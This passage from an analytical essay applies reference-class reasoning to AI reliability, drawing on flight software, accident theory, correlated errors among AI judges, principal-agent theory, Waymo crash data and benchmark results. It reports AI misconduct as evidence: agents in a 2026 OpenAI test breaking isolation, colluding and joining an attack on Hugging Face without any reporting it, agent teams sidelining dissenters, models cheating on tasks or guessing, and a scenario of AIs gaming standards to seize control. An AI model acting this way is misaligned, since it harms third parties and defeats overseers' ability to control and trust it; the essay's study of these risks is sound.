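P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect).

Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and ask for tests to show that it is still unlikely to fail. Aviation regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, so their case for reliability depends entirely on how likely the software is to be perfect.

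Researchers at City, University of London, have since developed conservative Bayesian methods for combining such beliefs with test results, and have applied them to driverless cars, among other things. An assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the method uses the worst case consistent with them. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program is perfect but has no idea how often it would fail otherwise. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 10,000 without one is at least 93%, whatever the failure rate of an imperfect program is. That is much higher than 9%, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the assessor's initial 90% confidence that the program is perfect.

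Nobody can start from a 90% probability that a frontier model is perfect, because its developers already know it makes mistakes. If the probability of perfection is zero and the assessor has no other belief to offer, the method guarantees nothing. It could help more with a simple monitor, which might be perfect.

How much of this can be quantified is still disputed. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that their basic message still held, but rejected the idea that the same numerical limit applies to all software.

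### The same class as grounds for pessimism

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, also reasons from software to AI but reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks we can infer a lot about future AI from the "abysmal safety and security of modern software". His evidence includes licence agreements in which developers disclaim all responsibility for their products, and internet-connected devices with notoriously poor security. *AI Risk in Terms of Unstable Nuclear Software*, an entry in a contest for public writing on AI safety, argues that AI models are at least as buggy as ordinary software, and that nobody can review or debug them.

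Neither of them gives a failure rate. A disclaimer shows who will bear the loss if a program fails, but not how often programs fail. The two sides also look at different software. Optimists tend to choose flight control, where mistakes are expensive and developers spend heavily to avoid them, while pessimists tend to choose consumer products that companies release quickly and patch later. A reader of the contest entry made the same point by citing the Space Shuttle, whose programmers worked from exacting specifications.

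If careful development separates the two groups, a frontier model is more like the consumer products, because companies release it quickly and its requirements are loose. This is a reason to expect frequent routine errors, although a company can still surround the model with the kind of safeguards that telephone engineers used.

Survivorship also makes the optimists' examples more reliable than new software usually is. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies launch 100 systems. Twenty are sound and have a 1% chance of failing badly each year, while the other 80 are poor and have a 30% chance. Each company withdraws its system after the first bad failure. About 24% of the systems fail in the first year. After ten years about 20 systems are left, nearly all of them sound, and about 4% of the remaining systems fail the next year. The failure rate has fallen by more than four-fifths because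 most of the poor systems have been withdrawn, although no system has been improved.

Real software also gets better as people fix it, so survivorship only partly explains why old systems are reliable, but its effect can still be large. Of the 1,047 commercial jets that Boeing lists as lost in accidents since 1959, 392 belonged to types that airlines no longer fly. Someone who judged jets only by the types in service today would miss 37% of the losses. People who judge software by the programs they still use make the same mistake, and they rarely have a list of the programs that disappeared.

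A newly released AI model should therefore be compared with other software at launch. Companies can withdraw bad AI models, as they do other software, but this safeguard only works if people notice the failure and can survive it. It protects much better against a stream of wrong refunds than against a single catastrophe.

The two sides also differ on whether to count attacks. A fault that ordinary users encounter once in 5,000 years may hardly matter to reliability, but an attacker who discovers it can trigger it every time. A program can therefore have an excellent reliability record and very poor security. Airbus excludes sabotage and terrorism from its accident statistics. This makes sense for judging how well aircraft work, but it means the statistics don't show what would happen if someone were trying to make them fail.

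AI agents often face attackers, because they read e-mails and web pages that strangers have written. A stranger can hide instructions in a message and keep rewording them until the agent obeys. The record of flight software is a better guide to an agent that handles only a company's own records than to one that answers messages from the public.

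## Arguing from human institutions

Unlike software, human institutions have parts that nobody expects to be reliable. Clerks mistype, witnesses misremember and doctors disagree, yet banks still balance their accounts. People draw opposite conclusions about AI from this record, depending on which institutions they have in mind and what they count as a failure.

### Two opposite arguments

The hopeful argument is that good organisation can make up for unreliable workers. In a bank, a second clerk checks the first one's work, nobody can both approve a payment and send it, and anyone who steals risks prison. Courts have appeals, and hospitals require a second signature for dangerous drugs. If these methods get dependable work out of people who are tired, careless or occasionally dishonest, they should do the same for AIs with similar faults. A bank doesn't need to know what its clerks are thinking,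 so it may not matter much that nobody can interpret a model's weights.

The worried argument treats the institution itself as the agent. A company can pursue a goal that few of its employees care about, and go on pursuing it after they have all left. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes Google in passing as "also an artificial agent", and the novelist Charles Stross has called corporations very old, slow AIs. Companies often drift from the purposes society has for them. Boeing was supposed to build safe aircraft, but it concealed MCAS from the pilots who had to fly with it. If governments still struggle to control companies after centuries of practice, they may do worse with agents that are faster and harder to inspect.

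The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the optimistic one is mostly about routine errors and the pessimistic one is about misconduct carried out competently. For example, a bank can process payments almost perfectly while selling its customers loans they can't repay.

Neither argument includes a base rate. Hospitals, a favourite example of the optimists, are not obviously dependable, since the World Health Organization estimates that around one patient in ten is harmed by health care. The pessimists' examples are mostly companies that made the news. Companies also consist of people, who can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist, which limits how far a company can go wrong. An organisation of AIs might not have this limit.

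### Accidents in hazardous technology

The best-known research on how institutions fail concerns hazardous technology. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are interactively complex, which means that their parts affect each other in ways operators don't expect and can't easily see. They are also tightly coupled, which means that one failure leads to another too quickly for anyone to step in. A nuclear plant has both properties. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so confusion there is rarely deadly.

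In 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. No single fault would have caused this, and the operators could not see how the faults interacted.

Perrow thought that no organisation could deal with tight coupling and complexity at once. Tight coupling requires central control and drilled procedures because there is no time to improvise, while complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise.

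Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to avoid serious accidents despite doing hazardous work. These "high-reliability organisations" included air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers. On a carrier, even a very junior sailor who sees a danger can halt flight operations, and in a crisis authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, list the traits that the psychologist Karl Weick found in such organisations, including redundancy, constant training (often in simulators) and a culture of vigilance. Leaders set the goals and the culture but leave decisions to the people closest to the work.

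The researchers chose organisations that already had good records, so this evidence alone cannot show whether the traits produce reliability. One would also need to know how many organisations had the same traits and failed.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. That history seemed to support the high-reliability theorists, since no weapon had ever exploded by accident, but Sagan found a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned that alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

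Another of his cases shows how a safeguard can create a danger. The US Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether an attack had really destroyed the base. In January 1968 a bomber on this mission crashed a few miles away with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the base and one of the bombs had gone off, commanders in the United States could have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack.

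Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. A high-reliability theorist can reply that something stopped the accident every time, which is what layers of protection are for. The absence of an accidental nuclear explosion can't settle this, because a 2% chance of one each year would still have left a 38% chance of none in the 48 years from 1945 to 1993. The near misses show that individual layers failed more often than official accounts suggested, but they don't show how many layers were left.

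Part of the dispute is about time. Williams and Yampolskiy describe how Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two theories by pointing out that an "inevitable" accident may take longer to happen than anyone will run the system. If the chance is one in 1,000 each year, a plant that operates for 30 years has about a 3% chance of an accident. Over time, though, staff find quicker ways to work and depart from written procedures, a process known as practical drift. An organisation can therefore be highly reliable for years, as the Berkeley group found, and then have the kind of accident Perrow described when an emergency requires everyone to follow the procedures again.

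### Applying accident theory to AI

In 2018 the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas argued that AI systems are prone to normal accidents because they are opaque, interact with other systems in ways that are hard to predict, and can act faster than people can step in.

Williams and Yampolskiy turned the theory into a checklist. For each thing an AI controls, they rate coupling and complexity from 1 to 5. They also ask how soon the AI's output takes effect, how well operators can see what is happening, how often they look, and whether they could correct a fault. They estimate the worst possible damage by imagining a hostile person in control of the AI.

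The checklist is useful for comparing designs. A refund agent that pays customers instantly is tightly coupled to their bank accounts. If its payments go out the next morning, staff have a night to notice an error such as 4,000 identical refunds. But the ratings depend on judgement and on where the assessor sets the boundary between the AI and the system around it. Nobody has shown that a system rated 5 fails more often than one rated 3, or by how much, so the ratings can't provide a base rate.

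Companies that use AI should be able to adopt some features of high-reliability organisations, such as rehearsing emergencies and letting any employee switch an agent off. But their staff will have less chance than air traffic controllers to build up experience, because the models change so often.

### What a second checker is worth

Much of the hopeful argument depends on redundancy, which can make an organisation far more reliable than anyone in it. If three people check a payment and each independently misses 5% of errors, all three will miss 0.05³ of errors, or 0.0125%.

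Now suppose that 2 of those 5 percentage points have a shared cause, such as a misleading form that fools everyone. All three checkers miss those errors. The remaining misses add almost nothing, so the combined miss rate is about 2%, or 160 times as high as before. Adding more checkers can't bring it below 2%.

Safety engineers call the share of a component's failures that have a common cause the beta factor. In this example it is 2/5, or 0.4. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies the idea to AIs that audit other AIs, and argues that they are worse off than ordinary redundant equipment because many run on the same underlying model. Two copies of a model share everything they learned, which is more than two human checkers share by using the same bad manual.

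Companies could have different models check each other's answers, so it matters how often those models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them, so they may not be better at checking each other.

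Later studies support the same conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting provides no way to identify which one.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much information nine judges from seven model families provided together. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. If the average correlation between the errors of n judges is φ, they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)φ) independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is 2.2, and adding more judges of the same kind would never raise it above 2.6.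 All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Hard items explained only a small part of the shortfall.

Shared failures can also be more common than the correlation between pairs of models would suggest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. Every model was wrong on 17 of them (5.2%), more than twice as many as the pairwise correlations predicted. No method of choosing among the models' answers could therefore get more than 94.8% right. With only 17 such problems, though, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and even a few mistakes in the answer key would matter.

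For two checkers with miss rates p₁ and p₂ and an error correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss an error is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to study whether pairing models from different families helps. Such pairing lowered the correlation, as judged from the models' internal activity, from 0.36 to 0.26. For two checkers that each miss 5%, this would lower the joint miss rate from about 2.0% to 1.5%, still six times the 0.25% that independence would give. In their own data, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, but it rose from 8.4% to 8.9% when they read the internal activity another way.

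They also suggest something like cross-examination. If two models both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", we can tell that both are wrong about one of the claims without knowing which claim is true. But this check will miss a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because its answers are consistent.

### Whether people are more independent

These results count against the hopeful argument only if people share fewer errors than models do. Some evidence suggests they do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, and cites earlier work that estimates the figure at 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about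 2.1.

Kohli's figure for humans is also higher, at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. This comparison favours people because Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer, so a mistake made by most annotators would count as correct.

Human institutions also benefit from variety, because someone turned down by one employer can apply to another. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of that difference is expected, since a weak applicant should do badly at most firms, but some of the 20% may have lost the second chances that disagreement between employers normally gives.

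AI checkers can still be useful. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked models whether long research reports and coding sessions met specific requirements. The best models did about as well as human annotators, and majority voting improved the results, though with diminishing returns. Chen found that a varied group of models beat repeated answers from one model when the models were of similar quality. A company can also use checkers that won't share a language model's misunderstandings, such as the simple monitors Rushby recommends.

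### Organisations of AI agents

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests the hopeful argument more directly. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams of agents with roles such as manager, specialist and reviewer. In ten of the twelve tasks, a consultancy had to advise a client whose goals could lead to misconduct. One of these tasks was based on Countrywide Financial, a US lender that settled claims of discriminatory lending. The other two tasks were software projects: a news recommender and a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

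Teams built on Claude Opus 4.1 did better on the business goals than single agents but kept less closely to the standards of behaviour that Anthropic trains its models to follow. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for those from single agents.

The transcripts suggest that the methods recommended in the hopeful argument were partly to blame. Division of labour meant that each agent had a narrow task, such as a financial projection, and ethical concerns that nobody had written into the task went unaddressed. Some agents objected, but the others ignored their e-mails and then stopped writing to them. Reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved the work without looking further. Sagan noticed a similar problem with human guards, who may make less effort if they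 expect others to cover for them.

The result depends heavily on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between teams and single agents almost disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks, but stayed the same for the news recommender. The two GPT models that Shen and colleagues tested mostly showed no gap. So organisation can make AI behave worse, but it doesn't always, and a result for one model doesn't reliably predict the result for another.

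The most serious known failure of an organisation of AIs happened outside any such experiment. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a difficult cybersecurity test, each meant to work in isolation. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, and that one gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue.

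The base rate drawn from this test depends on the reference class. About 58% of the agents that were in contact joined the attack, but those that joined were under 4% of all the agents in the test. The attack could also be counted as a single failure in a single test, which may be the most sensible choice because the agents influenced one another. Treating it as 700 separate failures is the same mistake as multiplying the error rates of three checkers who used the same misleading form.

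Investigators found only a handful of agents that had considered alerting OpenAI, and none that had done so. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of reporting the others, the chance of no reports would have been about 6 in a million. Either the agents were far less likely than that to report anything, or something they shared made them all unlikely to report. Human organisations rely a good deal on the occasional person who speaks up. Accountants divide duties so that fraud requires at least two employees, and recruiting an accomplice is risky because that person may tell the boss. An agent that approaches a copy of itself may face much less risk.

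### What principal–agent theory assumes

An employer (the principal) can't see everything a worker (the agent) does or knows, so principal–agent theory studies how pay and penalties can make good work in the agent's interest. Suppose a clerk could steal $1,000 with a 10% chance of getting caught and losing a job worth $50,000. The expected loss is $5,000, so a clerk who cares only about money won't steal it. Any chance of getting caught above 2% would deter this clerk.

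But contracts can't cover everything. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the reward that developers give an AI in training with a contract that pays a worker for each box carried across a room. Neither the reward nor the contract covers a vase that later appears in the way. A human worker walks around the vase, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks it over. The worker avoids it because the law and ordinary custom fill in what the contract leaves out, and a worker who ignored them could face a bill, a bad reputation or a guilty conscience.

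Frontier models have since learned much about custom from human writing, and most would probably know to avoid the vase. But the worker also has a reason to act on that knowledge. A model's reason has to come from training, since the model has no wages to lose and may not care about its reputation.

The same paper warns against rewarding only what is easy to measure. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. A developer that rewards an agent for closing customer complaints quickly could have the same problem.

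In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) examined how much of the economic research applies to AI. The table combines their points with those of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield.

| Usual assumption | Whether it holds for AI agents |
|---|---|
| The principal can't see everything the agent does or knows | Yes. Logs record actions, but not reliably the reasons for them |
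| The agent's interests differ from the principal's | Often to some degree, because training rewards only approximate what people want |
| Pay and penalties influence the agent | Unclear. AIs don't work for wages, though some might value other resources, such as computing power |
| Courts can enforce the contract | Yes for the companies involved, but perhaps not for an AI powerful enough to resist |
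| The principal knows what actions the agent could take | Doubtful, and more so as the agent becomes more capable |
| The principal is at least as capable as the agent | No, for tasks that the AI does better than people |

Liability therefore carries over best to AI when people bear it. A company that has to pay for its agent's mistakes has good reason to test and supervise the agent, even if the fine has no effect on the agent itself. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that principal-agent theory also fits an AI that delegates to other AIs. In that case, both principal and agent may be unresponsive to ordinary penalties.

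### A dispute about agency failures

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has described a future in which AI systems gradually gain influence by gaming the standards people set for them, until humans can no longer take back control. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this fear doesn't fit the large literature on agency failures. In that literature, agents do take advantage of their principals, but the losses are usually modest. Hanson puts the burden of argument on anyone who considers AI radically different. His argument treats AI agents as new members of a familiar reference class.

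Carlier and Davidson answer that Christiano's scenario doesn't require unusually large losses. Economists call what an agent gains from its hidden knowledge or actions an agency rent. An AI could collect ordinary rents for years and then use them to gain power, much as an employee could save up an ordinary salary and buy a gun with it. The theory covers the size of the salary but not the gun. It also can't settle how large the rents would be. They tend to grow as tasks become more complex and harder to monitor, but competition reduces them, and AIs are easy to copy. (If the competitors are all copies of one model, though, they may not compete very hard.)

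The literature is even less helpful for a sudden catastrophe, in which an AI does something nobody anticipated. Most of its models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, which rules out this kind of surprise. Carlier and Davidson searched extensively but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. They also warn that small changes in a model's assumptions can change its conclusions.

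Hanson objected that one can criticise any theory for its assumptions. That is a fair defence of economics, but it doesn't justify using this literature as a reference class. A reference class needs past cases, and much of the literature consists of mathematical models. If hardly any of those models include a very capable agent with a weaker principal, even a thousand of them with modest losses can't show how often such an agent harms its principal.

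Carlier and Davidson suggest in a footnote that rulers killed by their own guards might be a closer comparison. An armed guard is stronger than the ruler at the moment of attack, and a guard who succeeds may have little to fear from the courts. Historians could at least estimate how often this happened by counting the killings and the years that guards served. But the guards were human, and each could not be sure that the others would join in.

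## Using the record of AI systems themselves

For many AI systems already in use, one can count how often they fail instead of comparing AI with aircraft software or banks. Counting avoids the question of whether AI is more like a program or an employee, but it still requires choosing a reference class.

A company that wants to know how often its refund agent will make mistakes could count only its current model's mistakes on its own refunds. Those cases are the best match, but there are few at first, and the count starts again when the company changes models. It could add earlier versions of the model, then refund agents at other companies, then everything people do with AI agents. Each step adds cases but makes them less alike. By the end, most of the cases would involve writing code or searching the web, and their failure rate would be a poor guide to refunds.

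### Driverless cars and human drivers

Driverless cars are the AI systems whose failure rates are easiest to measure. A mile is a natural unit of exposure, US law requires companies to report crashes, and there is over a century of human driving to compare against.

By the end of June 2026, the cars of Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% lower, or about 840 fewer crashes over that distance.

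Waymo got the 0.67 from the crash reports it has to file. The 3.77 took more work, because human drivers cover different roads and don't report everything:

- Waymo used crash and mileage records only from the counties where its cars operate. It gave more weight to the districts where they drive most, since dense districts have more crashes.
- It tried to match the type of vehicle and road, so it kept only passenger vehicles and left out freeways.
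- It counted vehicles in crashes instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's own rate is of the second kind, so the human rate has to be too.
- It raised the police figures to allow for unreported crashes. The US road safety agency estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes.

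These choices are sensible, but they affect the result. Without the last adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. The human rate also varies much more between cities, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86. The reduction is larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%) mostly because the human rate is higher there.

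In an independent study, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made the comparison differently, using about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024. They read descriptions of the driverless cars' crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police, instead of estimating how many crashes people fail to report. They thought a police report was at least possible for only 22% of the crashes. The table compares the two sets of results for injury crashes per million miles.

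| Area and analysis | Human drivers | Waymo cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All areas, Waymo | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| All areas, Teoh and colleagues | 1.49 | 0.28 | 81% |
| San Francisco, Waymo | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% |
| San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues | 1.27 | 0.31 | 76% |

The overall reductions are almost the same, although the rates behind them differ by a factor of more than two. This is reassuring, because each analysis uses its own method but applies it equally to humans and Waymo cars. Comparing Waymo's 0.67 from one analysis with the lower human rate of 1.49 from the other would give a reduction of only 55%. The close match is partly luck, because Teoh and colleagues had only 14 Waymo injury crashes, and their estimate of 81% could easily have been anywhere from 68% to 89%.

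The two human rates for San Francisco differ by a factor of five. Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes explains only part of the gap, since its figure is still about 4.6 without it. Much of the rest is probably because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo concentrated on the districts its cars use.

The reduction is smaller when crashes without injuries are included. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 3% more in Austin. The Austin figure is weak evidence because it comes from two Waymo crashes.

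A critic could also object to which human drivers are used for comparison. The average driver is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Someone who is always sober and careful would want to know whether a Waymo is safer than other careful drivers, but nobody has good figures for how many miles such people drive. Insurers can at least separate out people with newer cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models, so narrowing the class made little difference there.

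Another objection is that driverless cars often have nobody inside to get hurt. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes Teoh and colleagues kept in their analysis were empty. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not a car is occupied, and that crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle were also down by 82%. That seems to answer most of the objection.

This record covers only Waymo, not driverless cars in general, because no other company published enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had 41 driverless crashes that people might have reported to the police, but without its mileage Teoh and colleagues could not tell whether that was a high or low rate. Cruise stopped running driverless cars in October 2023, the same month one of them dragged a pedestrian. People who now judge driverless cars by Waymo's record are therefore leaving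 out a company that stopped. Teoh and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo does not yet operate.

### Why deaths are harder to judge

Crash injuries are common enough for a driverless fleet's driving record to be a practical test of safety, but deaths are too rare. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. Human drivers in the United States had 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the same zero-failure bound that applies to flight software, a fleet could show with 95% confidence that its injury rate was no higher than that of human drivers by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury. To show the same for deaths, it would have to drive 275 million miles without one.

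Waymo had driven almost that distance by June 2026, but 275 million miles would pass the test only if nobody died. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million. Waymo publishes deaths only in a combined category with serious injuries, because it has not driven far enough for a separate comparison to be statistically significant. Its cars had about 3 crashes in that category, compared with the 58 it would expect from human drivers.

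Passing the test would also show only that the cars are no worse than average. If they were 20% safer, Kalra and Paddock calculate that it would take 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it. Waymo drove roughly 50 million miles in the spring of 2026, and at that pace 11 billion would take more than 50 years. Larger improvements take far fewer miles to detect. If Waymo's cars cut deaths by 80%, about as much as they seem to cut injuries, 580 million miles would give the company a better than 80% chance of showing that they are safer than average. It could cover the remaining distance in under two years.

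The choice of human benchmark also matters. Kalra and Paddock counted deaths on all roads and in all vehicle types, whereas Teoh and colleagues counted vehicles in fatal crashes, excluding freeways, and only in cities where Waymo operates. Teoh and colleagues' figures come to about 2.2 such vehicles per 100 million miles, and at that rate 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough. The benchmark also changes over time. The US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars improved, so a fleet that needed 20 years to match the old rate might not match the new one.

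### A good record on the wrong roads

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and that another had apparently tried to get around highway patrol officers holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

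The 82% figure gave no basis for predicting this, because Waymo had driven too few freeway miles to draw useful conclusions and had left freeways out of the comparison. The analysis also counts only crashes, and Waymo stressed that nobody was hurt or hit at the construction site (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). A car can drive into work zones many times without affecting its crash rate, as long as nobody is in its way.

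The regulator may have overreacted to a few near misses, and passengers who switch to human drivers on the freeway may now be in more danger, but Waymo has not published the freeway comparison that would show whether they are. The regulator also had a more relevant record. Waymo's cars had driven into construction zones in May, and the restrictions and fixes that followed did not prevent it from happening again. These events are hard to turn into a rate, though. The three cars at the closure ran the same software and met the same cones, so it makes more sense to count one failure than three.

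A refund agent could run into the same problem. If it has handled 100,000 shoe refunds and the company starts selling concert tickets, it has no record of handling refunds for cancelled concerts.

### Whether frontier AI is one class

General-purpose models do thousands of different jobs, and no single unit measures use across all of them the way miles do for cars. Most published figures come from tests, and the figures vary enormously.

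The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The average of these five rates is about 25%, which is not close to any of them. Rates can also vary widely among models from the same developer, since those of the two Google models listed here differ by a factor of nearly eight.

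The average record of these five models is weak evidence about a new one. In the formula for combining a narrow class with a broad one, k is the number of cases the broad class counts for, and it shrinks as the members of the class differ more. For these five models k is about 1, so if they were the only models we had data on, their combined record would be about as informative about a new model as a single test run of that model. This estimate of k is somewhat low, because the five include the best and the worst models on the list. But even if k were 10, an afternoon of testing the new model would provide more evidence than the combined record of the others.

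A single model can also look excellent or poor depending on the task. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and the model got the right final answer on 49. With so few problems, the true error rate on such calculations could still be as high as 11%. The researchers first marked several of the model's answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. When a model makes so few errors, errors in the answer key affect its score as much as its own do.

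Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reports a much worse figure for the closely related GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). On a test of factual knowledge, the model guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, instead of admitting that it didn't know. This percentage excludes the questions it answered correctly, so it is not the share of all its answers that were wrong. A hypothetical model that knew the answer to 60% of the questions and guessed at the same rate would answer about 24% of them wrongly and decline to answer the other 16%.

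The rankings change with the test, too. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least of all the models Gray Swan tested, but it guessed far more than Gemini 4 Argon, which guessed on only 4% of the questions it could not answer. Someone who wants a model for unsupervised work and someone who wants one to look up facts could reasonably disagree about which is more reliable.

"Frontier AI" is too broad a reference class for estimating how often a system will fail. The failure rate varies a great deal by model and by task, so the class is not homogeneous by Salmon's definition. It may work better for predicting which questions AI will get wrong, since different companies' models often give the same wrong answers. But anyone who says that frontier AI has an error rate of 5%, or of 50%, still has to specify the model and the task.

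### Time horizons

METR puts tasks of different difficulty on one scale by timing how long they take skilled people. It has a model attempt the same tasks, which are mostly in software, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people take. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts an 80% success rate.

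A model's 50% and 80% time horizons can be far apart. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter 50% horizon, at 2 hours 42 minutes, and a slightly longer 80% horizon, at 32 minutes. These estimates are very uncertain, so the difference between the 80% horizons may be noise. Still, someone choosing between the two models could not have relied on the 50% figures to predict which would make fewer mistakes on half-hour tasks.

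Models have improved a lot since then, and the best ones now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they are still far from reliable on such tasks. Most businesses would not accept a payment system that worked 80% of the time, and the curve is little help at the success rates they need. Extending Claude Opus 4.5's curve to a 99% success rate gives an implausible horizon of about seven seconds. This mostly shows that a curve fitted to tasks a model often fails is a bad guide to tasks it nearly always gets right.

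Time horizons are more useful for comparing one generation of models with the next. They are the closest thing general-purpose AI has to a long-run trend in reliability, although they measure the length of tasks that models can complete at a fixed and rather low success rate.

### Whether a record survives an update

Any record of an AI system covers versions that the developer may already have replaced. Waymo pools the data from all its software releases, because splitting the miles between them would leave too few crashes in each. At about 4 million miles a week, a release that ran for four weeks would have around 11 injury crashes at the usual rate. A release that was 50% more dangerous would have about 16, but a release with the usual rate could easily have that many by chance.

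Waymo's record has held up well across many releases. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes after 170 million miles, and the figure was the same after 220 million (Waymo, 2026) and 271 million. Each figure covers all the earlier miles too, which hides small changes. But a large deterioration would probably have been visible, because a reduction of only 70% on the last 50 million miles would have lowered the overall figure to about 80%.

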